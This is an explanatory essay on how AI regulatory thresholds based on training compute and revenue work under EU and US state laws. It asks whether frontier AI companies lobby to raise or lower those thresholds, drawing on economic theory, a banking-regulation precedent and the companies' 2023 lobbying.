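# Do Frontier AI Companies Push Regulatory Thresholds Up or Down?

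## What is an AI threshold, and in which directions can it be moved?

An AI threshold is a legal cut-off that determines which AI models and developers have special duties. Laws aimed at the largest general-purpose models mostly use compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, and size tests, which are based on a sum of money, usually the developer's annual revenue. Developers above a threshold may have to publish a safety framework (a written plan for managing severe risks), report serious incidents to a government office or hire an outside auditor, while those below it have lighter duties or none.

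Compute thresholds entered AI policy in 2023. Officials, lawmakers and AI companies have argued over where to set them, in the EU, in Washington and later in several US states. There are two accounts of what the companies want. The moat claim is that incumbents already selling leading models at scale favour low thresholds and heavy obligations, because these cost new competitors more than they cost the incumbents. The near-threshold claim is that companies whose models or revenue are close to a threshold lobby to raise it or narrow what it covers. A threshold consists of several settings, and a company can ask to raise one and lower another in the same letter, though both accounts describe a threshold as simply moving up or down.

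### Training compute and why laws count it

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, software feeds the model text cut into fragments called tokens and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Each arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number performed during training is the model's training compute. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) compares this total to the number of times the beads on an abacus move. The totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large.

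Developers can estimate the figure with a short formula. For standard language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction, and roughly four more to work out the corrections. Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well over the EU's line of 10^25 and about a third of the way to the 10^26 that American states use. To reach 10^26 at the same size, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

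The Commission also lets developers calculate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they actually reach. With 16,000 chips that peak at 989 trillion FLOP per second and run at half that speed (the peak speed and utilisation in one of the Commission's examples), the invented model would take about 53 days to train. The guidelines require only that the estimate be accurate to within 30%, whichever method the developer uses. So a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true figure is slightly above 10^25.

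*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives several practical reasons for basing thresholds on training compute, even though the worry is what a model can do. Training a leading model requires a great deal of compute. A developer can estimate the amount, but not the model's abilities, before training starts, and an outsider can check the amount afterwards. Because so much compute is expensive, the threshold also keeps universities and most small companies out of scope without a written exemption. Compute also tracks performance. A model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, although its usefulness at real tasks improves less evenly.

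Compute is only loosely linked to risk, though, because it stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions built on layered proxies tend to drift from their purpose. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year. Maldonado adds two further problems in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Through distillation, a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output and get much of the larger model's capability with less compute. Reasoning models also use much of their compute to answer questions after training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends using compute thresholds as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

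### The thresholds now on the books

The figure of 10^26 first gained legal force in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. No model on the market had crossed it when Biden signed the order. According to Maldonado, Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025.

Four statutes now use compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text consolidated to 27 July 2026, keeps the EU AI Act's original threshold of 10^25. California's SB 53 (reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from the AI legislation archive AGORA) uses 10^26, as does the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Latham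 & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical".

| Law | Compute threshold | Size test | Duties above the compute threshold | Further duties for firms that also meet the size test | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable) | None | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft | None | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
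| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million revenue in the previous year | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise catastrophic-risk assessments | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | As in California, plus registration with a state office and a share of its costs | 1 January 2027 |
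| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same | Transparency report; incident reports | Safety framework and risk summaries, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | 1 January 2027 |

The revenue test may be a more important difference than the tenfold gap in the compute column. In the three states, the heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is a developer above 10^26 FLOP with more than $500 million in revenue. Revenue includes that of affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large group counts as large. Article 51 has no revenue test, so a start-up above 10^25 FLOP falls into the same category as Google.

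The EU number, however, is only a presumption. A developer above it can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and so should not count as a systemic-risk model, the Act's term for the top category. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer, whose duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that the developer has already made a dangerous model safe. It can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The state laws have no provision for exempting weak models above their number or including strong models below it.

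### How each number can change

Only the EU lets an executive body change the number itself. Article 51(3) directs the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" so that it reflects the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a binding measure that the parent law empowers it to adopt and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission wrote in its Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that it could adjust the value, add further thresholds, or do both.

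Keeping a compute threshold in line with the "state of the art" can mean lowering it or raising it, depending on which models it is meant to cover. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports two rates, both from data that end around 2024. Algorithmic improvements had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, and the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a threshold meant to keep covering every model of a given ability should fall about sixfold in two years, while one meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise sixteen- to twenty-fivefold. The Commission's questions and answers refer to continuing to "single out the most advanced models", which favours raising it, but Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvement as a reason for revision, which favours lowering it. A company can therefore find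 support in the Act for a request to raise or lower the threshold.

California's procedure is weaker because its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. The department must review the definitions every year, with a first report due by 1 January 2027. It took public comments until June 2026 on a form with separate fields for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so a company could comment on the compute number and the revenue figure separately. The department has to consider how easily a developer can tell in advance whether the law covers it, and how easily an outsider can verify the answer. It must also align with any federal definition, as far as that fits the law's purposes. A number that Congress adopted could therefore affect California's even if the federal law left state rules in place.

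In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services will recommend updates from 2028. The office can also write rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements, so duties can grow by regulation. But it probably cannot change the 10^26 compute threshold, because a regulation generally cannot override a definition in the statute, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains. In Illinois, the state's emergency management agency would recommend updates from 2029 under the engrossed bill (the text before enactment) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

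The remaining route is ordinary amendment, which any legislature can use at any time. New York has already used it to change the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, this narrowed the class of large developers. The number 10^26 appears in both versions of the law.

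### The settings a firm can lobby on

New York's amendment is one example of how a law's coverage can change while its headline number stays the same. A firm that wants to alter its position under a law can try to change at least seven things.

- The compute number. Raising the EU's 10^25 to 10^26 would lift the invented model above, at 3.6 × 10^25, out of the presumption.

- The size test. A test that a developer must meet in addition to the compute threshold can only shrink coverage. The final text of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had one in the form of a $100 million floor on training cost. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the floor changed nothing at first, because 10^26 FLOP then cost more than that anyway. As computing got cheaper, it would have exempted more and more models.

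- Which compute counts. The Commission's guidelines include the compute that a developer spends on generating private synthetic training data, even data it throws away. They leave out the training of a parent model used for distillation. These rules can decide a case. A developer that spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on its main training run and 3 × 10^24 on synthetic data is over the EU line, and would be under it if only the main run counted. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, has recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that this would let developers move much of a project's compute into exempt activities. They would count distillation parents too, so by their standard the Commission's own rules have a hole.

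- When a modified model counts as new. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the invented model that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. California's definition of a frontier developer turns on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, which appears to spare a company that lightly adapts another's model.

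- A capability test. Its effect depends on one conjunction. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models above 10^26 FLOP *or* models of similar expected performance, which widened the law. A test that asked for high compute *and* high capability would narrow it. The EU's rebuttal procedure works rather like the second, except that the developer has to prove its case.

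- The weight of the duties. Illinois and California draw the same line, but a large developer just above it must pay for a yearly audit only in Illinois. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer. A firm may care much more about that clause than about where the line sits.

- Who may change the number. A firm that expects a friendly regulator may want delegated power, and one that fears a hostile regulator may want the figure fixed in statute. The final SB 1047 split the difference. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the compute number, while only the Legislature could have changed the cost floor.

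Because these settings interact, a law can lower its compute threshold and still cover fewer companies. Suppose a country has eight AI developers and a law that covers anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, regardless of company size. Six developers have done so: three with billions in revenue and three start-ups with less than $500 million each. The other two, a software company with $2 billion in revenue and a start-up with $80 million, have gone no higher than 4 × 10^25. The legislature then lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 and adds a $500 million revenue test. The law now covers the software company but no longer covers the three start-ups it used to, so the total falls from six firms to four.

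This proposal cuts the threshold to a tenth of its previous level and exempts every start-up. The three largest companies may have more models under the law than before, because their mid-sized models now count. Anyone who sorted company submissions by whether they asked for a "lower threshold" would count this proposal as evidence for the moat claim, even though it adds burdens only to established firms.

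## What does each claim predict, and how can they be told apart?

Before treating a company's proposal as evidence of its motives, it helps to work out what each claim predicts the company will ask for in each setting. Those predictions depend on who pays to comply with a duty and who gains when someone else has to pay.

### Where the moat claim comes from

The moat claim applies an older idea from economics, that established companies often want regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Because a cash subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, he expected established firms with political influence to seek control over who may enter instead. Most of his examples were outright barriers. For instance, the board that licensed American airlines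 had not allowed a single new trunk line since 1938. An example closer to a modern threshold was a limit on truck cargo in Texas and Louisiana in the early 1930s. Trucks could carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railways. Stigler thought the railways' part in that rule was beyond dispute.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and an essay in ProMarket criticises his "as a rule" as an overclaim. The economist Sam Peltzman takes a milder view, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. Drug-safety testing, for example, may be good for patients on balance and still favour large drug makers, because they can absorb its cost more easily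 than small ones. So if a law burdens start-ups more than it burdens Google, that is not, by itself, evidence that Google asked for it.

The thresholds now in force do not bar anyone from the market, so the moat claim needs a mechanism other than a ban. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises its rivals' costs more than its own. The rivals then produce less or charge more, and the dominant firm can raise its own price or take some of their customers. The firm profits only if the price it can charge at its old level of output rises by more than its own average cost. Salop and Scheffman list government regulation among the possible tools, and note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

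Their model works mainly through marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A safety framework or a yearly audit is mostly a fixed cost, about the same for a thousand customers as for a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, say that earlier theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost gives a surviving rival little reason to charge more per customer, so it helps the incumbent mainly by driving rivals out or deterring new ones. The AI market may be vulnerable to this. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, find that high training costs and low running costs already push the market for the best models towards a few producers, and they warn that incumbents could lobby to deter entry. They also recommend safety standards for the most capable models, so they evidently don't think the danger of capture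 rules such standards out.

It is also hard to infer a company's motives from a letter it signs. When Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations as a government economist in the 1970s, he was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this by comparison with laws that close bars on Sundays, which Baptists support for moral reasons and bootleggers support because they sell more when the bars are shut. Similarly, an AI company could sign a letter asking for stricter rules because it fears a catastrophe, competition, or both.

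### The charge against Anthropic

The best-known use of the moat claim against an AI company came on 14 October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* traces the exchange to Anthropic's opposition to a proposed ten-year bar on state AI rules and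 its support for California's SB 53.

Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he replied that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", and that he would prefer one federal standard to state laws. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his fuller argument that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily comply with, and so eliminates start-ups and open-source models as competitors.

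The word "only" is hard to defend. If Anthropic can easily afford to comply with a rule, Google can afford it even more easily, so compliance costs could protect Anthropic from smaller firms but not from its largest rivals. The part of the charge about start-ups is more plausible. Clark's reply about thresholds addresses that part, and whether it succeeds depends partly on the numbers.

### What a revenue test does to the moat

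Suppose, for illustration, that the duties cost every covered developer $5 million a year, regardless of size. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, and 10% for a start-up with $50 million. The large company may even come out ahead if it takes enough business from the start-up. If it keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it recovers its $5 million by winning $10 million of the start-up's sales, a fifth of the total.

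Now add a test that exempts any developer with $500 million in revenue or less.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost with no revenue test | Cost with a $500 million test |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million (10%) | Nothing |
| $600 million | $5 million (0.8%) | $5 million (0.8%) |
| $10 billion | $5 million (0.05%) | $5 million (0.05%) |

The start-up pays nothing, so the duties give it no reason to leave the market or raise its prices. The large company still pays $5 million but gains nothing at the start-up's expense. A purely self-interested incumbent should therefore oppose the revenue test, or ask for a very low threshold.

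This supports Clark, with some reservations. The $600 million company still pays about 17 times as large a share of its revenue as the $10 billion one, so an incumbent might hope to hold back mid-sized rivals. Start-ups above the American states' compute threshold also keep the lighter duties, and the argument does not apply in the EU, which has no revenue test. The content of a duty can also shield some companies from competition. A rule that required developers to be able to switch off every copy of a model would be easy to meet for a company that runs its models on its own servers, but it would stop another company, however large, from releasing a model for anyone to download.

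Revenue may also be the wrong measure for a start-up funded by investors. In 2024 a model above 10^26 FLOP cost more than $100 million to train, so duties costing $5 million would have added less than 5% to the cost of that one model. At the same price per FLOP, a model trained with a tenth of the computation would have cost more than $10 million, and the same duties could have added almost half to its cost. The moat claim pairs heavy duties with *low* thresholds because a high threshold covers only developers who can already afford very large training runs.

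### What the near-threshold claim rests on

The near-threshold claim rests on a simpler argument. A company saves money from a higher threshold only if the change takes one of its models, or the company itself, out of the law's scope. If the EU raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the developer of a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would save the whole cost of that model's systemic-risk duties. Developers of models trained with 8 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^26 FLOP would save nothing on them, because the smaller model is already below the threshold and the larger one would still be above it.

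One company could own all three models, so "near the threshold" describes a model or a revenue figure better than it describes a company. How much such a company benefits from a higher threshold depends on how the law assigns its duties. The EU's duties apply to each systemic-risk model, so exempting the middle model reduces the company's obligations even if the largest is still covered. In California, a large developer must have a safety framework whether it has one model above the threshold or several. Raising California's threshold past a company's second-largest model would spare it a transparency report or two, but it would still need the framework.

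Companies also plan for future models, so even the developer of the smallest model has a reason to lobby now if its next one will exceed the threshold. A one-off increase in the threshold does not help a fast-growing developer for long. If its training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, as that of leading models did up to 2024, a developer at 3.6 × 10^25 would pass 10^26 in eight or nine months. A company trying to keep up with the leaders should therefore care more about regular increases, a revenue test or generous counting rules than about a one-off increase. A company content to stay well behind the leaders could benefit from a one-off increase for years.

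### A precedent from banking

American banks fought over a threshold of this kind for several years. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, put banks with $50 billion or more in assets under stricter supervision, including yearly stress tests of whether they could survive a severe recession. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* (2018), banks between $50 billion and $100 billion were freed from nearly all the stricter rules, while those between $100 billion and $250 billion kept the Federal Reserve's stress tests, and the Federal Reserve could choose to apply other rules to them. Aldrich (2018), in *Winners from the Senate's regulatory relief bill*, counted nearly 30 banks that gained from the higher threshold.

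Banks near the old $50 billion threshold lobbied hard to change it. Zions, with $65 billion in assets, was the smallest bank above it. Its chief executive, Harris Simmons, told senators that the bank had spent well over $25 million on outside consultants for stress testing and sent the Federal Reserve about 12,500 pages a year. In *Testimony of Harris H. Simmons* (2017), he asked Congress to drop the $50 billion figure and let regulators weigh several signs of risk. According to The Lever, Silicon Valley Bank's president told a Senate panel in 2015 that the bank would soon reach $50 billion and that $250 billion was a better threshold, and the bank spent more than half a million dollars on federal lobbying over the next three years. Fortune (2023) reported that it had just passed $50 billion when the threshold changed. New York Community Bancorp had $49.6 billion in assets, and Fortune's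 *Biggest Rollback of Bank Rules Since Dodd-Frank Clears House* (2018) quoted its chief executive welcoming the chance to do "more deals and bigger deals".

Somewhat larger regional banks joined in. American Banker's *Regional Banks Form Trade Group in Fight Over SIFI Threshold* reported that ten midsize institutions set up a trade group for the fight. SunTrust and BB&T, which each had about $190 billion in assets, had no recorded lobbying spending before the crisis. Each spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2014, according to American Banker's *Regional Banks Face Big Test in Fight Over $50B Systemic Label*.

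The new threshold did not help banks above $250 billion, and some of them asked for a different kind of test. A Banking Exchange list from around 2015 puts U.S. Bancorp at $410 billion, PNC at $351 billion and Capital One at $307 billion. All three signed a letter asking Congress to replace the fixed threshold with a test based on size, complexity and links to other institutions, which might have exempted them too. The letter is imperfect evidence that banks split by size, because the 19 signatories listed in American Banker's *Regional bank execs urge Senate to raise SIFI limit* also included Zions, SunTrust and other banks well below $250 billion. Still, the big regional banks pushed for a rule that could help them, and Aldrich lists them among the losers because the final bill kept a simple size limit.

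If the moat claim held for banks, I would expect JPMorgan and Citigroup to have defended the old $50 billion threshold, since it imposed costs on their midsize competitors. Fortune's 2018 article describes them lobbying for looser capital rules for themselves and doesn't mention them defending the threshold. This is weak evidence against the claim, because a bank that wanted to keep a burden on its competitors would be unlikely to say so publicly.

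The regional banks' self-interest also did not make them wrong. Simmons cited a Treasury research office's risk scores, which were lower for about two dozen regional banks combined than for JPMorgan or Citigroup alone. But Silicon Valley Bank grew to about $220 billion by early 2022 and collapsed in March 2023. Knowing why a bank wrote to Congress would not have helped anyone foresee either fact.

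### Predictions for each setting

The following table shows what the two claims predict for AI companies. The middle column assumes an incumbent well above both the compute threshold and any revenue test, and the right-hand column assumes a company close to one of them.

| Setting | Moat claim: the incumbent asks for | Near-threshold claim: the nearby company asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Compute number | A lower number that catches smaller rivals | A number high enough to clear its current or next model |
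| Size test | No test, or a very low one | A test set above its own revenue |
| Which compute counts | Everything, including synthetic data and the parents of distilled models | Only the main training run |
| Modified models | Duties after modest changes, so that firms building on others' models are covered | A high bar, if it builds on others' models |
| Capability test | High compute *or* high capability | High compute *and* high capability, or an easy rebuttal |
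| Weight of duties | Heavy fixed costs, such as yearly audits | Lighter duties, in case it fails to escape them |
| Who may change the number | A body likely to lower it | A body likely to raise it, or automatic increases |

Both claims can be true, since they mostly describe different companies. They conflict when an incumbent has a model near the threshold. Suppose one company sells both the 3 × 10^26 model and the 3.6 × 10^25 model from the example above. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would exempt its smaller model, but also every rival model in the same range. The near-threshold claim predicts that the company will ask for the increase, while the moat claim predicts that it will resist.

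The size test is the most useful setting for judging incumbents. A company with $10 billion in revenue saves nothing from an exemption for companies under $500 million, so it has no reason to care about one under the near-threshold claim, but it has a reason to object under the moat claim. Requests from large companies for such exemptions would therefore count against the moat claim, as would requests to raise the compute threshold above their smaller rivals' models or to lighten duties for everyone.

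A start-up exemption is better evidence against the moat claim if the AI company put it in its own draft than if the company accepted it in someone else's. Small firms often do better in politics than in the market, as Stigler noted. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. An AI company may therefore accept an exemption simply because the bill would fail without one. If the company later asked lawmakers to shrink the exemption, the moat claim would look much stronger.

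It would count against the near-threshold claim if companies far above a threshold pushed to raise it as hard as companies near it did, or if companies near it asked to leave it unchanged. "Near" needs to be defined before anyone reads the letters, or researchers will stretch the definition to include whichever companies complained. For compute, within a factor of ten seems reasonable, because a developer's training compute can grow that much in about a year and a half. The claim also predicts that a company's interest in a threshold should grow as its models approach it and fade once they are well past it.

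### Other motives for the same letter

If a company asks for strict rules because it is worried about what AI could do, it should want thresholds that follow capability and duties that bind itself. It should also oppose a blanket revenue exemption, since a small company can build a dangerous model, but the moat claim predicts the same objection, so this doesn't help tell the motives apart. A record of voluntary safety work doesn't settle the question either, because complying with a law that requires safety frameworks costs little for a company that already publishes them. Support for duties that cost the company more than they cost its rivals is better evidence of sincerity. Dropping a demand once it starts to affect the company's own products would count against it.

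Other companies may mainly want one rule everywhere. A developer that sells across the United States and Europe must check its models against each definition, and might accept a stricter threshold in order to have only one. Such a company would ask each legislature to copy the existing text, and would favour preemption, meaning a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. It would ask for matching definitions even where they bring more of its own models under the law, whereas a company that asks for them only when the other jurisdiction is more lenient is seeking leniency.

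A company that would prefer no law will still propose amendments while a bill is moving, because a higher threshold is its next-best result. Those amendments can look the same as the ones the near-threshold claim predicts. If lawmakers grant them, a company worried about one number should object less, while a company opposed to the whole law should find a new objection. Positions on preemption help to separate this motive from the wish for uniformity, since a company that wants one rule will ask Congress to replace the state laws with a federal standard, while a company that wants none will accept preemption without a replacement. If a company endorsed a bill with binding duties while its passage was still in doubt, that would be strong evidence against the claim that it wants no law.

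## What did firms ask for in 2022 and 2023, before any threshold was law?

No government had set a compute threshold for AI models in 2022 or most of 2023, so companies could propose where to set one. They addressed both the EU and the US Congress. EU lawmakers had been working on the AI Act since April 2021, and wording from a company's paper could end up in the law. Congress was holding hearings but had no broad AI bill close to passing, so a proposal to senators committed a company to very little.

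### Licences in Washington

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), proposed requiring developers to have a licence or registration to build and release models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". In his spoken answers, which Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*, he was more specific, calling for a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, tests that a model must pass before release (for example, whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet), and independent audits.

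Senator Jon Ossoff asked Sam Altman where the law should draw the line. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, and that the figure "could go up or down as we discover more efficient algorithms". He would have preferred a threshold based on capability, and suggested covering models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for much more powerful future systems.

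Six days later, Altman and two colleagues put the exemption in writing in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models "below a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They thought existing systems were about as risky as other internet technologies. They said the threshold could be based on capability or compute, and they expected that an international body would eventually need to inspect developers above it and restrict what those developers deployed.

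Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, endorsed Altman's call the same month. Microsoft's *Governing AI* proposed licences for "the small number of AI models that are very advanced in their capabilities". The company said it did not want to regulate the "rich ecosystem" of existing models. It would have started with a compute threshold, which it considered imperfect and unlikely to last, and moved to a capability threshold soon afterwards. To get a licence, a developer would have had to notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the risks, have outside experts test the model, and monitor it after release. Microsoft also wanted the government to license the datacentres used to test or run these models. In September it backed a licensing plan from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (Microsoft, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, 2023).

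Other large companies favoured different approaches. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, wanted rules for particular uses of AI. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked her whether the United States should have an AI agency, she answered "I don't think so", although she accepted that some tools might need a licence. Google recommended, in a white paper that Microsoft quoted with approval, that existing regulators extend their own rules to AI. It is therefore hard to treat licensing, which OpenAI and its main backer Microsoft supported, as the policy of incumbents in general.

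### Was licensing an attempt to build a moat?

The licensing proposals are the best early evidence for the moat claim, because an agency that can refuse a licence can keep a competitor out however much money it has. That power is much closer to the control over entry that Stigler described than a safety report requirement, which costs a competitor money.

Vipra and Korinek warned that calls for regulation from the heads of Google and OpenAI could entrench those companies, whatever their intentions. They also noted that OpenAI was rapidly commercialising its products while voicing concerns about safety. At the Senate hearing, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, described a form of regulatory capture in which "only the big players" could bear the burden of regulation. Hawley said that the industries federal agencies regulate usually end up controlling them.

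Microsoft's proposal to license datacentres fits the critics' case particularly well. Microsoft sold datacentre capacity, and OpenAI had developed GPT-4, its leading model at the time, in a Microsoft facility in Iowa. Requiring highly capable models to run in licensed datacentres would also have made it difficult to release such a model for anyone to download, as Meta did with its less capable Llama 2 that July. Microsoft answered part of this objection in advance, saying that developers could choose among several licensed suppliers or qualify to run their own datacentres.

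When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman said one danger was slowing down start-ups and open-source projects. He said regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google" and on the few other leaders, and he warned against a burden that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one could not. He did not want to exempt small developers from everything, since a smaller model can still do great harm.

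The exemption is the main difficulty for the moat claim, which predicts heavy duties with a *low* threshold. OpenAI and Microsoft proposed heavy duties with a high one. The timing strengthens this objection. Vipra and Korinek discuss a memo by a senior Google engineer, leaked that same month, which argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had significant barriers protecting it and that open-source development was the key to the market. An incumbent that shared this fear and wanted the law to address it should have asked for licences for ordinary models. OpenAI instead proposed exempting them, before any legislator had made an exemption a condition of passing a bill.

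I don't think this answers the charge, for two reasons. First, neither company gave a number. "Significant" could have meant almost anything by the time a bill passed, and Microsoft offered to help governments define the threshold. Second, a high threshold still protects incumbents in the most valuable part of the market. Any company hoping to catch up with OpenAI would eventually have needed a licence from an agency that OpenAI had helped to design. OpenAI would have needed one too, though perhaps not soon. Altman told Hawley that the company was not training GPT-4's successor and had no plans to start within six months.

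The proposals therefore fit a narrower version of the moat claim, that leading firms want to control entry to the frontier but are content to leave small developers alone. They fit genuine fear of future systems about equally well. Marcus, who had raised the problem of regulatory capture, also wanted licences, modelled on the approval of new drugs. Sitting beside Altman, he told the senators that Altman's sincerity was apparent. Altman's later conduct is better evidence of his motives than his manner at the hearing. Fortune (2025) described his Senate testimony in May 2025 as "worlds away" from his earlier call for licensing.

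### Duties for deployers in Brussels

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. Those used in areas such as hiring, education or policing would count as "high-risk" and carry strict duties, while most others would carry few. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because a customer can use the same model to write a poem or rank job applicants. Lawmakers had to decide whether the duties should fall on the company that builds the model or on the deployer, the company that applies it to a particular use.

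Google and Microsoft argued that the obligations should fall on the deployer. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a Time article based on documents released by the Commission, showed that OpenAI took a similar position in 2022. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September, OpenAI followed up with a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, but it accepted that customers could use the model, which preceded ChatGPT, in high-risk ways.

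In the white paper, OpenAI also asked lawmakers to drop a draft amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it generated text or images that people could mistake for human work. It wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to choose from. It also wanted to be able to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.

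Lawmakers largely went along with the companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) that by early 2023 both the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament had put off the question of general-purpose AI. ChatGPT's success reopened it. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. That same month, Microsoft told the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes quoted in the group's *Byte by byte*. In June Parliament adopted a position that dropped the high-risk label and created a separate category with lighter duties for "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI told Time that it had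 supported the new category.

This episode is strong evidence against the moat claim. A high-risk label for every general-purpose model would have imposed heavy duties with no threshold, and so would have hit the smallest developers hardest. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all lobbied against European lawmakers' proposal for such a label, even though it would have given them a moat. The alternative they wanted also served their own interests, but not in the way the moat claim describes. It would have moved the cost of compliance from the companies that build the models to their customers, many of them much smaller than Google.

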